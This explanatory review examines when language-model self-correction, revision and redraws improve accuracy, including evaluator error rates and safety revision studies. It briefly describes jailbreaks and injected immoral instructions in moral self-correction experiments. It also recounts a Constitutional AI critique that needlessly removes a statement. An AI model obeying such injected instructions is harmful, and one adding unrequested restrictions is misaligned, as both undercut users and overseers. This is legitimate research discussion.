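In CorrectBench's most striking result, Self-Refine raised the average score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. This is also its least convincing result, because the starting score was lower than the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on questions that normally have four options. The models may often have failed to give answers in the form the scorer expected, and a second pass could then fix the form without making the science more accurate.

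Tie and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult datasets using Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to test its draft and then answers them. Claude fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, a far better ratio than GPT-3.5's in 2023.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found much less improvement on open-ended work. Its 1,000 problems span 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities, and each comes with a checklist of about ten points that a good answer should cover. The generator does not have access to the checklist. It has up to five turns and decides whether to keep revising.

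Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3%, a gain of only 1.8 points over the turns, and GPT-5 scored 29.1%. The commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did between 0.8 points worse and 2.6 points better. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with a reputation for checking its own work, lost 0.1 points. Yet most of the large models did very well when Lee and colleagues told them which points they had missed, so the hard part was again working out what was missing.

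Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they thought revision could help. They gave five models one revision each on logic problems, reasoning tests, expert-level exam questions and word games. Revision improved the pooled results of the five models on every benchmark.

The biggest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula line by line. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors and almost never damaged a correct answer.

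Changes elsewhere were smaller. On the open-ended part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 80.9% to 82.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 28.8% to 31.9%. Stav and colleagues asked two other models to rate how easily a solver could verify an answer to each BBEH task. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to have larger average gains from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match), which fits the condition Kamoi and colleagues proposed two years earlier. This evidence is suggestive at best because the ratings came from language models.

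Small models improved little even with considerable help. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Each model retried only the questions it had answered wrongly. In the main experiment, the model saw the correct answer, wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by 4.4% on average.

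In a simpler version, the model was told only that its previous answer was wrong. The average gain across 31 combinations of model and dataset was 2.45 percentage points, but the median was 0.89, and three combinations account for nearly half of the total gain. All three involve multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where knowing that one option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from. The model also retried only wrong answers, so it had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. A small model that had to find its own mistakes would probably do worse.

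### Why the studies disagree

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. The prompt for a satisfiability problem contains everything the model needs to check its answer, whereas in RefineBench the model has to guess what an expert would want from an essay. The effect appears even within a single model, as Claude Sonnet 4 successfully revised answers to competition maths problems but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench.

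A model can fail to correct itself even when its answer is easy to check. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani et al., 2026) compared several revision prompts on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 and a solution can be verified in seconds. GPT-4o mini solved 38.8% of the puzzles at first. One revision with a Self-Refine prompt lowered that score to 25.5%, while the paper's own method, Self-Thought, raised it to 87.8%. The much stronger DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7% to 52.0% with Self-Refine.

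In Self-Thought, the model writes an abstract description of the problem, with its variables, constraints and type, and uses that to produce a new answer instead of criticising its draft. This may avoid some of the pressure to find fault. But it also looks rather like solving the problem again with a better plan, and the same description might have helped just as much before the first attempt. By the standard that Kamoi and colleagues set, a fair comparison would also let the model use the description for its first answer.

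Starting accuracy can make the same revision behaviour helpful or harmful. Suppose that a share *p* of first answers are right, and let *q* and *c* again stand for the shares of bad answers fixed and good answers corrupted. If the model revises every answer, accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − p)q − pc

Revision therefore helps only when *p* is below *q* / (*q* + *c*). With the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in CorrectBench, that break-even point is about 84%. At those rates, revision would raise the accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time and lower the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time.

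The table below applies this to four of the experiments, with the published figures converted into shares of the wrong and right first answers.

| Model, task and source | First answers right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers corrupted | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability (Stav and colleagues) | 76% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert exam questions (Stav and colleagues) | 14% | 17% | 63% | 22% |
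| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24, Self-Refine prompt (Rahmani and colleagues) | 85% | 33% | 45% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini, Game of 24, Self-Thought (Rahmani and colleagues) | 39% | 83% | 5% | 94% |

A model's score can rise after self-correction even if the model judges its own answers poorly. In the second row, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0% on the exam questions even though it abandoned 63% of the answers it had got right. Its score rose only because it had so few right answers to lose. On these numbers, DeepSeek-R1 was a better judge of its own work on the Game of 24, but it still lost 33 points because it started from a high score.

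The stopping rule determines which answers are at risk of gaining errors through revision. Huang and colleagues showed that a rule based on correct labels removes this risk, and Igitkhanian and Arakelyan removed it by design. In RefineBench, the generator could stop at any point, so a model that accepted its answers too readily would leave its score unchanged. Stav and colleagues revised every answer, which gives a model more chances both to fix errors and to introduce them.

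Models also differ in how readily they replace their first answers. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a set of target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. At that rate, the model is replacing drafts by default instead of evaluating them. The other four models improved in the same game, and Haiku did not do this in the other tasks, so an operator could not have predicted the problem from the model or the task alone.

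The strongest models may have less to gain from correction. Tie and colleagues found that added correction methods barely improved DeepSeek-V3's performance on most datasets. They suggest that models trained for reasoning already check their work before they answer, and Stav and colleagues explain the smaller improvements in the Gemini Pro models similarly. This is plausible, but it cannot explain the results on RefineBench, where even the strongest models scored only about 30% and had plenty of room to improve.

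### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can try training a model to correct itself if prompting does not work reliably. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that rewards a model for good second attempts at a problem. On competition maths problems, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first, which the paper presents as the first significant gain of this kind. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training, but most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers, a rate that fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

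The model's ability to correct itself depended partly on which drafts were used in training. A simpler method, which trained the model to imitate pairs of wrong and corrected answers, did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs that the model had not written. But it made the model worse at correcting programs it had just written.

Rahmani and colleagues describe three of the successors that followed in 2025. S²R uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to verify its answer as well as correct it. STaSC repeatedly trains small models on correction data they generated themselves. SuperCorrect trains a small model on reasoning templates from a larger one.

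In CorrectBench, a version of SuperCorrect built on a 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 70.2% on competition maths, against a baseline of 41.7%. Tie and colleagues use one baseline figure for several trained models, so part of the 28-point difference may come from starting with a maths model. Another method in the same comparison, DCoT, scored 15.6 points below the baseline on school maths. Training can help, but it seems to help most on problems that resemble the training data, and an operator who rents a model through an API usually cannot train it.

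### When the generator's own verdict triggers the retry

In a controlled retry, the break-even point applies only to the drafts that fail the check. In the earlier illustration, 80 bad drafts and 45 good ones failed, so 36% of the failed drafts were good. At DeepSeek V3.1's rates on the exam questions, the retry would fix about 14 drafts and corrupt 28. At DeepSeek-R1's rates on the Game of 24, it would fix 27 and corrupt 20, and at GPT-4o mini's rates under Self-Thought, it would fix 67 and corrupt two. Rates from puzzles will not carry over exactly to a finance assistant, but they show how much the result depends on the revision prompt.

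That illustration assumed an evaluator that catches 80% of bad drafts. A generator reviewing its own work may catch far fewer. In 2023, ChatGPT missed at least three-quarters of its maths errors, so a retry triggered by its own review would seldom have started. Newer models do better where the check is mechanical, as the satisfiability results show. RefineBench gives little reason to expect the same where the check requires expert judgement, as it does for many alignment failures.

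The operator can make the generator's job easier by asking narrower questions. Deciding whether a draft is prudent, or in the client's best interest, takes the same judgement that produced the draft. But the generator can check sentence by sentence whether the draft names a company or describes one closely enough for a reader to identify it. The Halden draft would probably fail the check for companies even if the generator rated the shares a prudent purchase. None of these studies tested models on an operator's policy, so this is an inference from the satisfiability problems and the list of politicians, but narrower questions are easy to try.

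The retry prompt should also allow the generator to return its draft unchanged. If the only evidence that the draft broke a rule is the generator's own doubtful verdict, a prompt that states the violation as fact adds the pressure that halved GPT-3.5's score on the commonsense quiz. Before relying on this method, an operator can test it on a few hundred drafts that people have already labelled, count how many of the bad drafts and how many of the good ones the generator flags, and record what it does to each. If it flags few of the bad ones, a better retry prompt will not help, and the operator needs a different evaluator.

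## Whether accurate feedback is enough for one good correction

A retry can fail for two reasons even when a separate evaluator supplies the feedback. The evaluator may be wrong about the draft, in which case the operator needs a better evaluator. Or the feedback may be right but the generator may fail to act on it, as in the weak correction of the Halden answer. A better evaluator will not help then, and the operator needs a different generator or a redraw.

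Most experiments don't separate the two causes, because a language model writes the feedback and nobody knows how good it is. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the first cause by using feedback that is always correct and complete.

### Revision with exact feedback

The tasks ask for short texts that a simple program can check. An exact-length task sets the word count and requires a few specific words or phrases. A lexical task requires particular words, sometimes at fixed positions or at the ends of sentences. A compositional task sets the number of sentences and either bans certain words or limits the length of each sentence. After each draft, the program lists every remaining violation. If a text is too long, for example, the list gives the current word count, the target and the number of words to delete. The same program decides whether the draft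 passes.

Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models on 480 tasks of each type, allowing up to eight revisions per task. Average success over the three types ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small open model, to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%.

Those results came after eight revisions, but a controlled retry allows only one. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of seven of the models had completed after the first draft, after one revision and after eight.

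| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 32.4 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 91.3 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 99.8 → 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 42.4 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 64.8 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.0 → 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 25.1 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 56.0 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.2 → 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 → 6.3 → 70.1 | 44.8 → 50.2 → 54.8 | 77.1 → 90.6 → 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 12.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 40.2 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 88.5 → 97.3 |
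| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 → 5.2 → 15.6 | 28.3 → 35.2 → 43.3 | 40.6 → 48.8 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 0.6 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 23.8 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 → 26.5 |

One revision raises GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 57.9% to 74.5%, and Claude Opus 5's from 52.9% to 68.7%. These increases are about 40% and 34% of the models' respective gains from all eight revisions. The near-perfect final scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a system would do if it stopped after one retry. GPT-5.6 Sol still fails two in three exact-length tasks after one revision, although the feedback gives the precise number of words to add or remove.

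Whether a revision succeeds depends as much on the type of task as on the model. One revision by Llama 3.1 8B fixed about 9% of the failed drafts on exact-length tasks, 10% on lexical tasks and 60% on compositional tasks.

Few operators care whether an answer has exactly 187 words, and removing a paragraph about Halden is surely easier than removing exactly 13 words. Some compositional tasks ban certain words, which is closer to an operator's rule against naming companies, and most of the stronger models did well on compositional tasks after one revision. But a complete list of violations is much harder to write for a value such as prudence than for any of these constraints. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusions to rules that a program can check.

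### Why correct feedback goes unused

To rule out weak first drafts as the reason for weak final scores, Jiang and colleagues gave several models the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama eventually succeeded on 76.2% of tasks, Gemma 2 9B on 33.8%, Qwen3 14B on 17.1% and GLM-4 9B on 12.9%. When Llama and Qwen3 14B both started from Qwen's drafts, which were worse, Llama still succeeded on 84.6% of tasks and Qwen on 15.8%, only slightly less than with Llama's drafts.

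An operator therefore has reason to consider a different model for the retry, as RAIL Guard does with its separate rewriting model. Model size is a poor guide for choosing one, since Llama 3.1 8B scored far higher than Qwen3 32B on exact length (79.4% against 30.0%), though slightly lower on compositional tasks.

Another experiment tested single edits by giving each model a text and a request to add or delete between one and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47.4% of the time and left the word count unchanged in 49.8% of cases. Yet Qwen's internal activations apparently encoded the feedback. A simple classifier trained on them identified whether the text was too long or too short with 88.0% accuracy, the same as for Llama. This suggests that the failure occurs between processing the feedback and making the edit, but it isn't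 proof, because a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use.

In most failed runs, the model also returned a draft that exactly matched an earlier one at least once. This happened in 84.8% of the failures on exact length, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks, though the strongest models had few failed runs. Among the first four revisions on exact length, 67.1% of Qwen3 14B's repeated an earlier draft, compared with 0.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The smaller models always chose the most likely next token, which probably made repetition more common than it would be with random sampling.

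An operator can check whether a revision is identical to the original draft with a one-line comparison before evaluating it again. A second evaluation of the same text has no benefit and may do harm, since the fault is still there and an inconsistent evaluator may pass it this time. If the revision step is deterministic and returns its input, running it again will return the same text. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) proposes using an unchanged revision as a signal when dividing a computing budget between revisions and redraws.

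Jiang and colleagues took runs in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had begun to repeat itself and deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, leaving only the task, the current draft and its list of violations. Both models then produced new text far more often. Llama's final success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.7% and GLM's from 3.3% to 8.3%, but most runs still failed. This fix also doesn't apply to a first retry, which has no earlier rounds to delete.

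Models show the same resistance on questions with known answers. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that they can keep a wrong answer even after targeted feedback from a critic with access to the correct one. The researchers ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, and found no full explanation. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly, and the researchers consider further training the most promising remedy.

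### When the evaluator is wrong

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) studies a system that has fallible evaluators and allows exactly one retry, which makes the experiment unusually close to a controlled retry. Seven models each answered 210 questions about UniProt, a public protein database, three times. To answer, a model writes a database query and reports the result. The main evaluators compare the query with an *ontology*, a formal description of the kinds of things in the database and how they relate. If the query conflicts with the ontology, the model gets one more attempt, and the second answer is final.

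An invented example from the study shows how such an evaluator can succeed or fail. Suppose an ontology allows only people to have birth dates. The evaluator catches a query that looks up Dublin's birth date to find out when the city was founded. If nobody has entered "population" in the ontology, the evaluator also flags a correct query for Dublin's population. And it passes a query that answers "Who founded Dublin?" with a list of people born there, because the ontology allows people to have birthplaces.

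The ontology that UniProt's own curators publish flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the right ones. Only 17.1% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 15.5% of all answers, so the flags were barely better than random.

Orzechowski and colleagues then compared two messages for the retry. The specific message identified the constraint and the part of the query that broke it, while the generic one was just a request to re-check the answer. With the specific message, the models fixed 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and corrupted 1.0% of the flagged right ones, compared with 20.2% and 0.2% with the generic message.

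The apparent advantage of specific feedback in these percentages amounts to about four answers. Out of 3,383 answers that the evaluator could check, the specific message fixed 28 and corrupted five, while the generic message fixed about 20 and corrupted one. In the preregistered comparison, which gives each model equal weight, the specific message improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points per flagged answer, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +3.1, so a difference of a few points in either direction remains possible. The researchers had expected this test to be inconclusive and treat the result as a limit on how large the benefit could be.

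Corruption rates were very low. An evaluator that was usually wrong told the models to reconsider hundreds of right answers, and the models kept almost all of them. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments on self-correction, models that were asked to review their answers changed many right ones to wrong ones. The models here probably did better because they could query the database again and confirm their answers.

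The result was very different when the language model that had answered the question also judged the answer, with access to the question, the query and the results. It caught 40.3% of the wrong answers, more than twice as many as the curated ontology, at about the same false-alarm rate (16.2%). Despite this better detection, the retries it triggered fixed 40 answers and corrupted 83.

The published rates imply that the language model flagged about 210 wrong answers and 460 right ones, so the retries fixed about 19% of those wrong answers and made about 18% of those right ones wrong. It is unclear why the language model's feedback did so much more damage than the ontology's. Its reasons may have been more persuasive, since a language model can write a convincing argument that a right answer is wrong, whereas a message from the ontology cites a constraint that the answering model can look up.

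### The net change in accuracy

These results show why an operator cannot judge a retry by the evaluator's accuracy or the repair rate alone. A short formula combines them. It needs five quantities:

- *w* is the share of first answers that are wrong.
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator flags.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that it flags.
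- φ is the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry fixes.
- κ is the share of flagged right answers that the retry corrupts.

A randomly chosen answer is wrong with probability *w*. The evaluator catches it with probability *c*, and the retry then fixes it with probability φ, so the gain in accuracy is *wc*φ. An answer is right with probability 1 − *w*, and the corresponding loss is (1 − *w*)*f*κ. The net change is therefore

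Δ = w·c·φ − (1 − w)·f·κ

If the evaluator flags every answer, *c* and *f* both equal 1, and this becomes the earlier formula for a model that revises everything. (That formula used *q* and *c* for the shares fixed and corrupted. Here φ and κ replace them, because *c* now stands for the catch rate.)

Suppose 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the evaluator is the curated ontology with its specific message. It flags about 47 of the wrong answers, and the retry fixes 13 of them. It also flags 126 of the 750 right answers, and the retry makes about one of them wrong. Accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points.

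The next table shows the same calculation for other evaluators in the study. The last column gives the share of wrong first answers above which the retry raises accuracy. All figures are percentages except the net change, which is in percentage points.

| Evaluator | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Fixed | Corrupted | Net change if 25% are wrong | Break-even share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
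| Curated ontology, specific message | 18.9 | 16.8 | 28.3 | 1.0 | +1.2 | 3 |
| Curated ontology, generic message | 18.9 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 0.2 | +0.9 | 1 |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 | +0.1 | 6 |
| First LLM-written ontology | 6.7 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 24.2 | −0.4 | 50 |
| Third LLM-written ontology | 43.4 | 24.3 | 30.8 | 6.0 | +2.2 | 10 |
| Language-model evaluator | 40.3 | 16.2 | about 19 | about 18 | −0.3 | 28 |

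The third LLM-written ontology has the highest false-alarm rate in the table but also the largest accuracy gain, because the models seldom changed the correct answers it flagged to wrong ones. The first has the lowest false-alarm rate but reduces accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote both from the same summary of the data, so an operator who deployed a single generated ontology would be relying on luck to get one that improves accuracy.

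False alarms still waste time and money, but their effect on accuracy depends on how the generator responds. If an operator can get κ close to zero, even a crude evaluator can be worth having. If κ is around 20%, the evaluator is worth having only if it is good or the generator is wrong fairly often. This is another reason to let the generator return its draft unchanged.

Some of these rates rest on very few answers. The 1.0% corruption rate comes from five answers, and the first LLM-written ontology's 24.2% comes from about 22 out of 91. The rates will also change with *w*. On a set of questions written by people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 11.8% correctly, so nearly every flagged answer would have been wrong, but a retry would probably have fixed a smaller share of them. A retry can also raise accuracy on one database and lower it on another. When the prompt contained an ontology derived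 from the data and the curated ontology was the evaluator, one retry raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B by 1.6 points on UniProt and lowered it by 3.8 on a corporate database.

The formula also assumes that the system delivers whatever the retry produces. In a controlled retry, the system evaluates the second draft too, which can block some answers that the retry corrupted but also some that it fixed.

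### How specific the feedback should be

There is a mathematical reason to expect specific feedback to help. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) models an answer as a chain of steps and analyzes how much the generator can learn from a failed attempt. If an answer has ten steps with three options at each, there are 59,049 possible answers. Feedback that an answer is wrong rules out only that answer. Feedback that the chain first went wrong at step two rules out all 6,561 answers that begin with the same two steps. To do much better than fresh sampling, the generator has to learn where the attempt failed.

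Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much detail matters when feedback is accurate. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model add one fault to each. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts deletes every account instead. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers with different amounts of help. The table shows how often each model resolved the fault.

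| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A statement that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| An instruction for fixing it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra piece of information helped both models. The smaller model benefited far more in absolute terms, but full instructions also removed about two-thirds of the failures that Gemini would otherwise have left. A language-model evaluator counted the fixes, and its verdicts agreed well with human annotators' verdicts. But every answer in this test had a fault, so the experiment didn't measure how often specific feedback leads a model to spoil a good answer.

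*Try Again, Don't Look Back* found no benefit from giving small code-writing models real test output instead of a bare notice of failure. The pass rate changed by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

Specific feedback seems to help when a real fault exists and the message identifies the change that would remove it, which would explain why these findings differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' fullest feedback specified what to change. Test output reports a symptom, such as a function that returned 5 instead of 7, and the model still has to find the faulty line. In the UniProt experiment, most of the flagged answers had no fault. Conductor's repair instruction is meant to identify the needed change, but a language model writes it, and nothing in the workflow checks whether it is correct before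 the generator carries it out.

Developers can train an evaluator to write better instructions. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models to create criteria for each answer, score the answer, explain the score, propose an edit and then make it. An edit might insert a missing step before the conclusion of a mathematical argument. The rewritten answer scored higher than the original in 73.17% of cases and lower in 6.72%. GPT-5 gave these scores and had also written the criteria and rewrites used for training, so the scores may partly measure how well the new models imitate GPT-5.

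An evaluator can also fail to recognise a good correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the planted fault with feedback but not without it, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of the two revisions. It chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% for revisions by the much weaker Qwen3 8B. Models seem to have trouble seeing the faults that similar models struggle to fix. This is a problem for a system that compares two drafts and delivers the better one, as SAFi does under its June rule, although SAFi scores each draft separately.

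### One revision or one redraw

A revision and a redraw each take one extra call to the generator, so a single retry allows a fairly direct comparison between them. The revision uses somewhat more compute because its input includes the failed draft and the feedback.

Most of the evidence comes from programming. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repair by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with independent samples from the same models, allowing both methods the same number of samples. Repair was not always better, particularly when few samples were allowed, and its success was hard to predict. It worked better when the system first generated a varied set of programs to repair. A model with one chance to correct its output has only one draft to repair and the smallest possible number of samples, which is the least favourable setting for repair in that study.

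In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, redrawing had a clearer advantage in small models. With eight retries, showing the model only its failed program lowered the pass rate by 6.1 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points at 3 billion, compared with redrawing. Redrawing also took the least compute at every size. At 7 billion parameters, the best revision method was 0.8 points ahead of redrawing, which was not a significant difference, and it used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

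Revision seems to become more effective relative to redrawing as models improve. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repairing a program over up to five attempts, using error messages, with drawing five independent samples on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Repair did at least as well as redrawing for all but the smallest of the four models, which had 8 billion parameters, and used fewer tokens for all four. Some of the saving may come from the design, since repair can stop at the first working program while redrawing calls for five samples.

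Model size alone does not determine whether correction works, though. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, gradually lost accuracy as it refined its own solutions. Its accuracy rose steadily when the researchers instead drew independent solutions and took the most common answer. The model was among those most harmed by errors in the prompt, so its results are closer to a worst case than a typical one.

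Jiang and colleagues did not include redraws in their main experiment. An earlier study they cite, by Stechly and colleagues (2025), compared correct feedback at several levels of detail with repeated sampling on arithmetic, graph colouring and planning. But Jiang and colleagues' exact-feedback results still allow a rough comparison. Tasks on which a model's first draft failed are harder than average for that model, so a new draft should succeed on them no more often than first drafts succeed overall. For GPT-5.6 Sol on exact length, a redraw should therefore succeed at most 5.2% of the time, while one revision fixed about 29% of the failed drafts. For Claude Opus 5, the figures are 7.3% and 38%. Revision clearly does better here, because the generator almost never hits the target without being told how far off it was.

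The same reasoning is inconclusive for lexical tasks. Claude Opus 5 fixed about 25% of its failed drafts with one revision. The upper limit for a redraw is 52.9%, so the true rate could be well above or below 25%.

The choice between correcting an output and starting again depends mostly on whether the generator lacked information that feedback can supply, such as the word count, or made a slip. For weaker models, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* similarly suggests repairing a program when the error message points to the fault, and starting again when the program runs but gives the wrong result.

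False alarms reduce the gain from a redraw because it always discards the original draft, whereas a revision prompt can let the generator keep a good one. The net-change formula also applies to redraws, with φ as the chance that a new draft is good after a bad one and κ as the chance that it is bad after a good one. In Watts and Sokol's test with the password, 11 of 50 drafts were bad, so redrawing on that prompt would fix about 78% of the bad drafts it replaced and spoil about 22% of the good ones. With an evaluator that catches 80% of bad drafts and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, the redraw raises the share of good answers by 12.9 points. To match that, a revision that never spoiled a good draft would need to fix about 73% of the bad drafts it received. If the evaluator wrongly failed 30% of good drafts instead, the redraw's gain would shrink to 8.6 points, and the revision would need to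 fix only 49%.

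## Whether revision makes harmful or misaligned answers safer

A harmful answer is often easier to repair than a wrong answer to a maths problem. The generator can delete the harmful part or decline the request, whereas correcting the maths requires a right answer that it may be unable to produce. Results from puzzles and word counts may therefore underestimate how often revision makes harmful answers safer.

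Revision without feedback still does badly on factual questions. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with five instructions to reconsider. Average accuracy fell under all five. It fell least with a neutral instruction, and instructions that pushed harder for a change turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

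Safety results are easy to inflate because a model can simply decline. If every request in a test is harmful and the scorer counts a refusal as safe, a generator that always declines gets a perfect score, and so does a program that replaces every failed draft with a fixed message. Revision therefore improves on an immediate refusal only if it gives people something useful without letting much more harm through.

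### Constitutional AI

The best-known early use of critique and revision for safety is a training method from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

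After each answer, the team used a fixed prompt to have the model identify specific ways in which the answer was harmful, unethical, biased, dangerous or illegal. They used a second prompt to have it rewrite the answer without that content. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The model then calls this an invasion of privacy in its critique and advises against the idea in its revision. The team repeated the cycle four times per user prompt, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random.

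Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes improved the answer further, but less noticeably. In one example, a user asks for advice on shoplifting, and the draft recommends stealing small items during busy hours. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique contains no objections, and the second revision is nearly identical to the first. The third critique is that the answer should state that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that mentioning illegality is too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggests a child, and the fourth revision removes the statement.

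Bai and colleagues also scored the revisions with preference models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. The team advises caution about the harmlessness gains because such scores become less reliable at high values.

This scoring was more independent than in many later studies, since the preference models learned from human choices and weren't used to make the revisions. But the researchers suspect that their human ratings from that period rewarded evasive answers, so the scores may have favoured bland text. The fall in helpfulness is also hard to interpret. An answer that stops explaining how to shoplift is bound to be less helpful to someone who asked for that, and the result doesn't show how revision would affect answers to ordinary questions.

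The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. When the team asked for a revision without a critique, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. In the word-count experiments, by contrast, the generator needed exact feedback because it could not detect how far off it was. For obvious harm, a general instruction to remove it may give a large model most of the information it needs. That would not be true for a narrow rule, such as a ban on describing a company closely enough to identify it.

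The team produced about 730,000 of these revisions and trained a new model on them, together with ordinary helpful answers. People who compared the models found the new one more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less helpful. No user received the revisions as answers, and one poor revision matters little among hundreds of thousands of training examples. In a controlled retry, the user gets a poor revision unless the second evaluation stops it.

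### Moral self-correction

A few months later, another Anthropic team tested whether models can avoid harmful outputs when told to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found strong evidence that they can, based on three experiments with models trained on human feedback. The ability appeared at 22 billion parameters and usually grew with model size and more training on human feedback. They suggest that models of that size can follow instructions and learn complex ideas of harm, such as stereotyping and discrimination.

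Although it is called self-correction, instructing a model to avoid harm is closer to writing a better first prompt than to giving it a retry. Later work has the same ambiguity. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model general instructions, such as a reminder not to rely on stereotypes, for up to ten rounds, without telling it what was wrong with its last answer. Performance on questions about social bias and on defence against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, peaked in the first round. Making text less toxic took about six rounds on average.

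These results are weak evidence that one retry is enough for bias and jailbreaks, because Liu and colleagues attached the first instruction to the original question. The first round therefore produced a first draft written with better instructions. The jailbreak task also asked the model to judge whether a response was harmful, not to rewrite it. One round was not enough for toxicity, the task closest to revising an answer. Like Huang and colleagues' result on writing sentences, these findings are a reason to put the policy in the generator's first prompt.

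Liu and colleagues also inserted immoral instructions at the second, fifth and eighth rounds. A measure of toxicity in the model's internal activations rose immediately, even after several rounds of good instructions. The model seems to have followed its latest instruction without becoming more resistant to bad ones, and the researchers agree with an earlier description of the effect as "superficial". An operator who repeats a hostile request in the retry prompt may therefore undo some of the benefit of asking for a safer answer.

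Researchers disagree about how well models can correct themselves on moral questions. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges the 22-billion-parameter threshold, while *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are neither morally sensitive nor able to use external feedback effectively. Both could be partly right, since a model can obey an instruction to avoid stereotypes without being able to recognise which of its answers contain them. A separate evaluator can identify those answers, but the retry would still suffer if models make poor use of external feedback on moral questions.

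### One critique and one revision

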